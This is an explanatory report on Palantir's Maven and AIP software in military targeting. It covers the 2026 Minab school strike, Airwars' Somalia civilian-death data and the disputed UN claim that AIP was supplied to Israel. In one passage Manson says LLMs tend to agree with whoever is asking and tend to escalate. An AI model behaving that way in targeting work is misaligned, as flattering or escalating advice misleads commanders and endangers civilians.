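Even if the October numbers are right, the military spends longer than 14.4 seconds deciding whether to bomb a building. Central Command's intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, built from satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources, along with "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, a specialist then matches a weapon to each target, the strategy staff assemble a war plan, and the operations staff turn it into orders, typically for two days ahead. The one person in Sankar's claim presumably starts from much of this work. The 14.4-second figure excludes the hours spent on it and any later review by lawyers or commanders.

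A planner who spends 14 seconds on each of a thousand targets can't repeat the earlier checks, which means opening recent imagery of each site, looking for signs of civilians and comparing the site with its record. A fast plan can therefore be no more accurate than the target database was that morning, unless someone else checks again before the weapon is released.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Drop Site News, which spoke to survivors, parents and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Jeremy Scahill, the investigation's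 lead author, said in Democracy Now!'s *The School That Became a Grave* (2026) that the school took at least two direct hits and that more strikes followed a couple of hours later, as parents and rescuers arrived.

The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is strong. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation, then still under way, had found the United States responsible (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the American strike was a war crime. By early October the Trump administration had still not acknowledged responsibility.

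Maven's part is much less clear. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it during the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Democracy Now!, the Pentagon was investigating in March whether Project Maven had played a role in the school strike. Al-Monitor reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Because Maven was used across the campaign, the target probably passed through the system at some point, but this doesn't establish whether Maven proposed the target, displayed one that analysts had chosen years before, or only helped to assign the missile.

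Early coverage focused on whether Claude had selected the school. In *Kill Chain* (2026), Kevin Baker argues that this question had almost no relationship to reality, because the targeting ran on Maven and hardly anyone was arguing about Maven. Baker is right that a military can send a missile to the wrong building using a database and a map, without a chatbot. Neither Baker nor the officials whom Klare cites attribute the choice of the school to an LLM. The UN mission's reported conclusion concerns the legality of the strike, not the software. Claude was in use in Maven during the campaign, so it is possible, but not established, that it handled text about the site.

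The error could have come from an outdated target record. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A record made before then and never corrected would have marked the school as part of a military compound. Satellite photographs taken weeks before the strike showed murals and a football pitch, according to Scahill, so checking recent imagery could have exposed such a mistake.

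Palantir holds that the armed forces are responsible for what they strike. "This is not our role to decide life or death," Louis Mosley, its head for the UK and Europe, told the BBC, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'*. Sankar said on CBS that targeting is a process and that AI is not picking the targets. These statements fairly describe who gives the order, but they don't establish whether the software showed those people accurate, up-to-date information. Palantir and the military may share responsibility for that.

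### Civilian harm in Somalia

Maven's backers hoped from the start that AI would protect civilians as well as speed up targeting. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, tested that hope against its own data on Somalia. The study concerns Maven's early vision models, which came years before the system included LLMs.

Maven's AI reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses that date to compare alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from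 about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher rate, 0.52 per strike. The rise from one in seven to one in five could be due to chance, since there were only 64 strikes in the first period.

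Other changes at about the same time could each have raised the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare those that did with those that didn't.

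In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version for The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this limited conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the extra deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures.

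It is doubtful that the early models protected anyone. According to Manson's book, the first generation detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures are not specific to Somalia, whose drone footage the developers had used for training. Manson also told Democracy Now! that Microsoft at one point found finer categories too hard and reduced them to two, people and vehicles. A model with only those categories can't help an analyst tell a fighter from a child. The vision models have since improved, and Manson warned against judging today's by these early cases.

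During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but people misjudged who was in it.

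LLMs can fail in ways other than making things up. Manson told Bateman that they tend to agree with whoever is asking, and that several studies have found they tend to escalate. Developers can have a model check its answer before showing it, and Manson said that much depends on how far the military's systems include such guardrails.

It may be impossible to work out error rates for past strikes. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Palantir advertises that its platform can log every action by a person or an AI agent. Either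 the military was not keeping such logs in 2024, or its logs did not link AI detections to the strikes that followed.

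## The UN report's claim that AIP was supplied to the Israeli military

Palantir also works for the Israeli military, but far less is public about that work than about Maven. The best-known claim comes from Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights in the occupied Palestinian territories. In her June 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, she wrote that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" Palantir had provided AIP. She didn't name the recipient in that sentence, but the one before it is about the Israeli military.

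The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints Special Rapporteurs to investigate a subject or a territory. They are unpaid experts and not UN employees. Albanese, an Italian lawyer, reported in her own name, so her conclusions are not those of the UN as a whole, although news coverage often calls such documents "UN reports".

### Three products and one footnote

Albanese named three products in the same sentence: predictive policing technology, infrastructure for building and deploying military software quickly, and AIP, which she said allows "real-time battlefield data integration for automated decision-making".

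"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a common standard in UN investigations, and it is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants on reasonable grounds to believe but convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Albanese was therefore claiming to have a well-founded suspicion.

The report supports its claims about all three products with a single footnote, which lists six sources without matching them to products. A 2017 Haaretz article evidently supports the policing claim, and a Palantir blog post on its Government Web Services the claim about the second product. The sources left for the AIP claim are Palantir's web page on AIP, a securities filing, and articles from The Nation and Responsible Statecraft. The web page explains what AIP does, not who has bought it. In a passage that Palantir later disputed, The Nation's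 article discussed an investigation of Israeli targeting software and argued that the software seemed to be of the same kind as Palantir's. The investigation never mentioned Palantir, and a similarity between products doesn't show who supplied the software.

Albanese gathered more than 200 submissions and wrote to over 45 of the companies she meant to name, of which 15 replied. Her letter to Palantir, dated 22 April 2025, made a stronger claim than the published report. Palantir's reply quotes her as writing that there were reasonable grounds to believe AIP was "being used in Gaza since October 2023". In the report she wrote only that Palantir had provided it. She kept the claim about predictive policing, but her paragraph on Palantir doesn't mention that the company had denied it.

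### The agreement of January 2024

Palantir's work in Israel grew soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In November the company told analysts that Israel was using Government Web Services, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Supplying Israel With New Tools Since Hamas War Started* (2024). That statement supports the second item on Albanese's list but does not concern AIP.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Bloomberg in Tel Aviv on 10 January 2024 that "we have begun supplying different products than we supplied before" the war. He declined to say which ones, so the interview is evidence that Palantir delivered new products, but not that AIP was among them.

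Palantir reached its agreement with Israel's defence ministry two days later. *Thiel’s Palantir, Israel Agree Strategic Partnership for Battle Tech* (Newman, 2024) quoted Palantir executive Josh Harris as saying that the two sides would use the company's technology "in support of war-related missions". They did not disclose what the technology was. The announcement shows only that Palantir agreed to supply some technology for the war.

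Newman then explained that Palantir had introduced AIP the year before and that it could analyse enemy targets and propose battle plans. This was background on the company, but some readers seem to have read it as part of the deal. The BDS Movement (2026), which campaigns for a boycott of Israel, states as fact that the collaboration "includes the deployment of" AIP, and describes the product in nearly the same words as Newman. Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies involved in the occupation, is more careful and refers only to AI-driven technology.

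### Sankar's statement to investors

The best public evidence that Israel received AIP comes from Palantir. Sankar told investors in February 2024 that the company had "surged support" so that Israeli forces and intelligence services could use four products: Gaia (its mapping software), Gotham, Foundry and AIP. He listed the uses as "tactical command and control, visual intelligence, forensics, readiness, and production", according to Palantir's *Earnings Call Transcript*. A second transcript of the call differs by a word or two but also includes AIP. Albanese's footnote lists no transcript of this call, though a transcript would have supported her claim far better than a product page.

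Executives can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so Sankar is unlikely to have made up the customer. But he had a reason to make AIP sound popular, since much of the call was about demand for it. Enabling an army to use software can mean anything from a trial licence to daily use in every headquarters. Palantir very likely delivered AIP in some form, but the scale is unknown.

Sankar did not say which product was used for which purpose. Readiness and production are largely about whether equipment works and whether factories deliver it. Tactical command and control is much closer to the fighting and can include assigning weapons to targets. Sankar's sentence would still have been true if the Israelis had used Gotham for command and AIP only to keep track of spare parts.

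On the same call, Karp said he was "exceedingly proud" that within weeks of the attack Palantir was involved in "operationally crucial operations in Israel". He did not name the operations or the software. His other remarks express only general support for Israel. In March 2024 he said he was willing to lose staff over that support, according to Fortune (2024), and in November 2025 he told investors that "we've supported Israel", according to Fortune (2025).

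In April 2025, Karp responded to an accusation that Palantir had killed Palestinians in Gaza with the words "mostly terrorists, that's true". Albanese treats this answer, along with Palantir's January 2024 board meeting in Tel Aviv, as a sign that the company's executives knew of Israel's unlawful use of force and meant to assist it. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigns for divestment, describes the remark in its company profile *Palantir Technologies Inc* as a public admission that Palantir is involved in the killing. Karp may have meant that, or he may have been commenting only on who had died, but he didn't identify any software in the remark.

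### What Palantir denied

Palantir answered Albanese on 22 May 2025. In its *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025), the company complained of "personal, partisan opinions" and called her allegations "wholly false". It said it complies with international and humanitarian law and proudly supports its Israeli partners "across a multitude of mission sets, programs, and contexts". It denied ever having supported predictive policing, in Israel or elsewhere, and said it does not conduct surveillance or sell software to enable unlawful surveillance.

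Palantir's most specific denial concerns two Israeli targeting systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Palantir said that it had not provided the technology for either system and was not involved with them. A month earlier, Palantir (2025) had written in a letter to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre that both systems predated its partnership with the defence ministry and were independent of it. Palantir's Louis Mosley has since repeated the denial on the BBC, according to Novara Media's *Palantir’s ‘Progressive’ Manifesto*.

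This denial is plausible. Israel has a large defence technology industry, and Shay Michel, an investor in the field, said in Globes' *What is Palantir doing in Israel?* (2024) that "even without Palantir, we have excellent systems today". Albanese's report doesn't contradict the denial, since it attributes both systems to the Israeli military. The part of her letter that Palantir quotes mentions neither system.

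Palantir's answer on AIP is much less direct. It quoted her allegation that AIP was in use in Gaza as one of her "truly egregious misstatements", but never said that it had not supplied AIP. It restated the allegation as a claim that Palantir provides "scaled, critical target identification and kinetic workflows" (roughly, software for finding and striking targets in large numbers), and then as a claim about Gospel and Lavender. It then wrote, "This claim is not true," a denial that could cover all work on targeting or only involvement in those two systems. Palantir did not say which Israeli units have AIP, what they use it for, or whether it has any role in choosing targets.

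In its reply, Palantir does confirm that it works for the defence ministry, and says this work began after 7 October 2023 and that all its earlier software went to civilian agencies. AFSC cites a source who claims that the spy agency Mossad had used Gotham for nearly a decade before the war, and that Israeli military intelligence tried it in 2014 but preferred an internal system. These claims fit Palantir's account only if Mossad counts as a civilian agency and an unsuccessful trial doesn't count as providing software.

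Palantir also said in the April letter that it assesses customers for risk before work begins, reviews new uses of its products, and builds its software so that human experts make the decisions that affect lives. It gave no results of any such review for Israel.

### Objections from Israel and the United States

Israel's mission in Geneva called the report legally groundless, defamatory and an abuse of Albanese's office. The Human Rights Council discussed it with her on 3 July 2025, and *HRC59* (Rodríguez Santillán, 2025) summarises the session. Six days later the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced sanctions on Albanese. He accused her of antisemitism and objected to her efforts to have the International Criminal Court prosecute, and to her letters to American companies, which he said made extreme and unfounded accusations. She dismissed the sanctions as mafia-style intimidation.

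The objections were about her fairness and legal conclusions. The Israeli government knows what software its army runs, but it did not say whether that software included AIP.

Albanese's legal argument would apply whether Palantir supplied AIP or Gotham. The International Court of Justice found in a 2024 advisory opinion that Israel's presence in the occupied territory is unlawful. She reasons that companies therefore have a prima facie duty to withdraw from any dealings connected with that presence, whatever the product. Palantir denies that its work breaks the law, and in its April letter it called genocide in Gaza a "contested and unadjudicated matter".

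### From supply to use

If the Israeli military has AIP, as Sankar's statement implies, it could have connected AIP to maintenance records and allowed it only to answer questions. It could also have connected AIP to intelligence on people in Gaza and allowed it to propose strikes. Albanese's phrase "automated decision-making" fits only some configurations, because the customer decides which actions need a person's approval. To find out how the military configured AIP, an investigator would need to know which data, models and actions it had connected, or hear from people who had used the system.

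Little of this is likely to become public soon. In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with which it had a separate dispute, Palantir (2026) said that its contracts limit how specific it can be, especially about customers in "secure government spaces". Under such limits, the Israeli military could use AIP in targeting without outsiders learning of it, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

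Palantir's silence about a system is also weak evidence that the company is involved in it. AFSC points out that Palantir has denied involvement in Lavender and Gospel but not in Where's Daddy?, a system that Israel used to detect when people it wanted to kill had entered their homes. AFSC argues that this leaves open the possibility that Palantir powers it. That possibility is open only because nobody has ruled it out, and Albanese attributes this system to the Israeli military as well.

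Secrecy can't fully explain Palantir's answer about AIP, because Sankar had already mentioned the product by name to investors. The company could presumably have told a UN expert the same thing fifteen months later.

### Newer evidence

AFSC's profile, updated in 2026, cites two claims from a biography of Karp. One is that the Israeli military used Palantir's software in several raids in Gaza that freed hostages. The other is that Israel relied on Palantir in its September 2024 attacks in Lebanon with exploding pagers, which killed dozens of people. AFSC's summary doesn't specify what the software did in these operations or whether it included AIP.

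Intelligence Online's *Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* (2026) reported in August that Palantir supplies the platform for a joint American-Israeli military intelligence centre at Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel. Employees of a contractor, Barbaricum, operate the software. AFSC describes the site as a US military compound that opened in October 2025 to carry out the Trump administration's plan for Gaza. Israeli officers may well see the platform's output, but if the customer is the American military, Palantir is not supplying the software to Israel. The arrangement also began after Albanese had published her report.

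Storebrand, Norway's largest asset manager, sold $24 million of Palantir shares in October 2024, eight months before the report, because it feared that Palantir's work for Israel might put Storebrand at risk of violating humanitarian law. In May 2026, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million contract between Palantir and the city's police, after activists had called for an end to all contracts with the company. Both decisions reflect judgements about Palantir, but neither adds any facts about AIP.

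A lawsuit could produce better evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over its contracts. No court seems to have done so about AIP in Israel.
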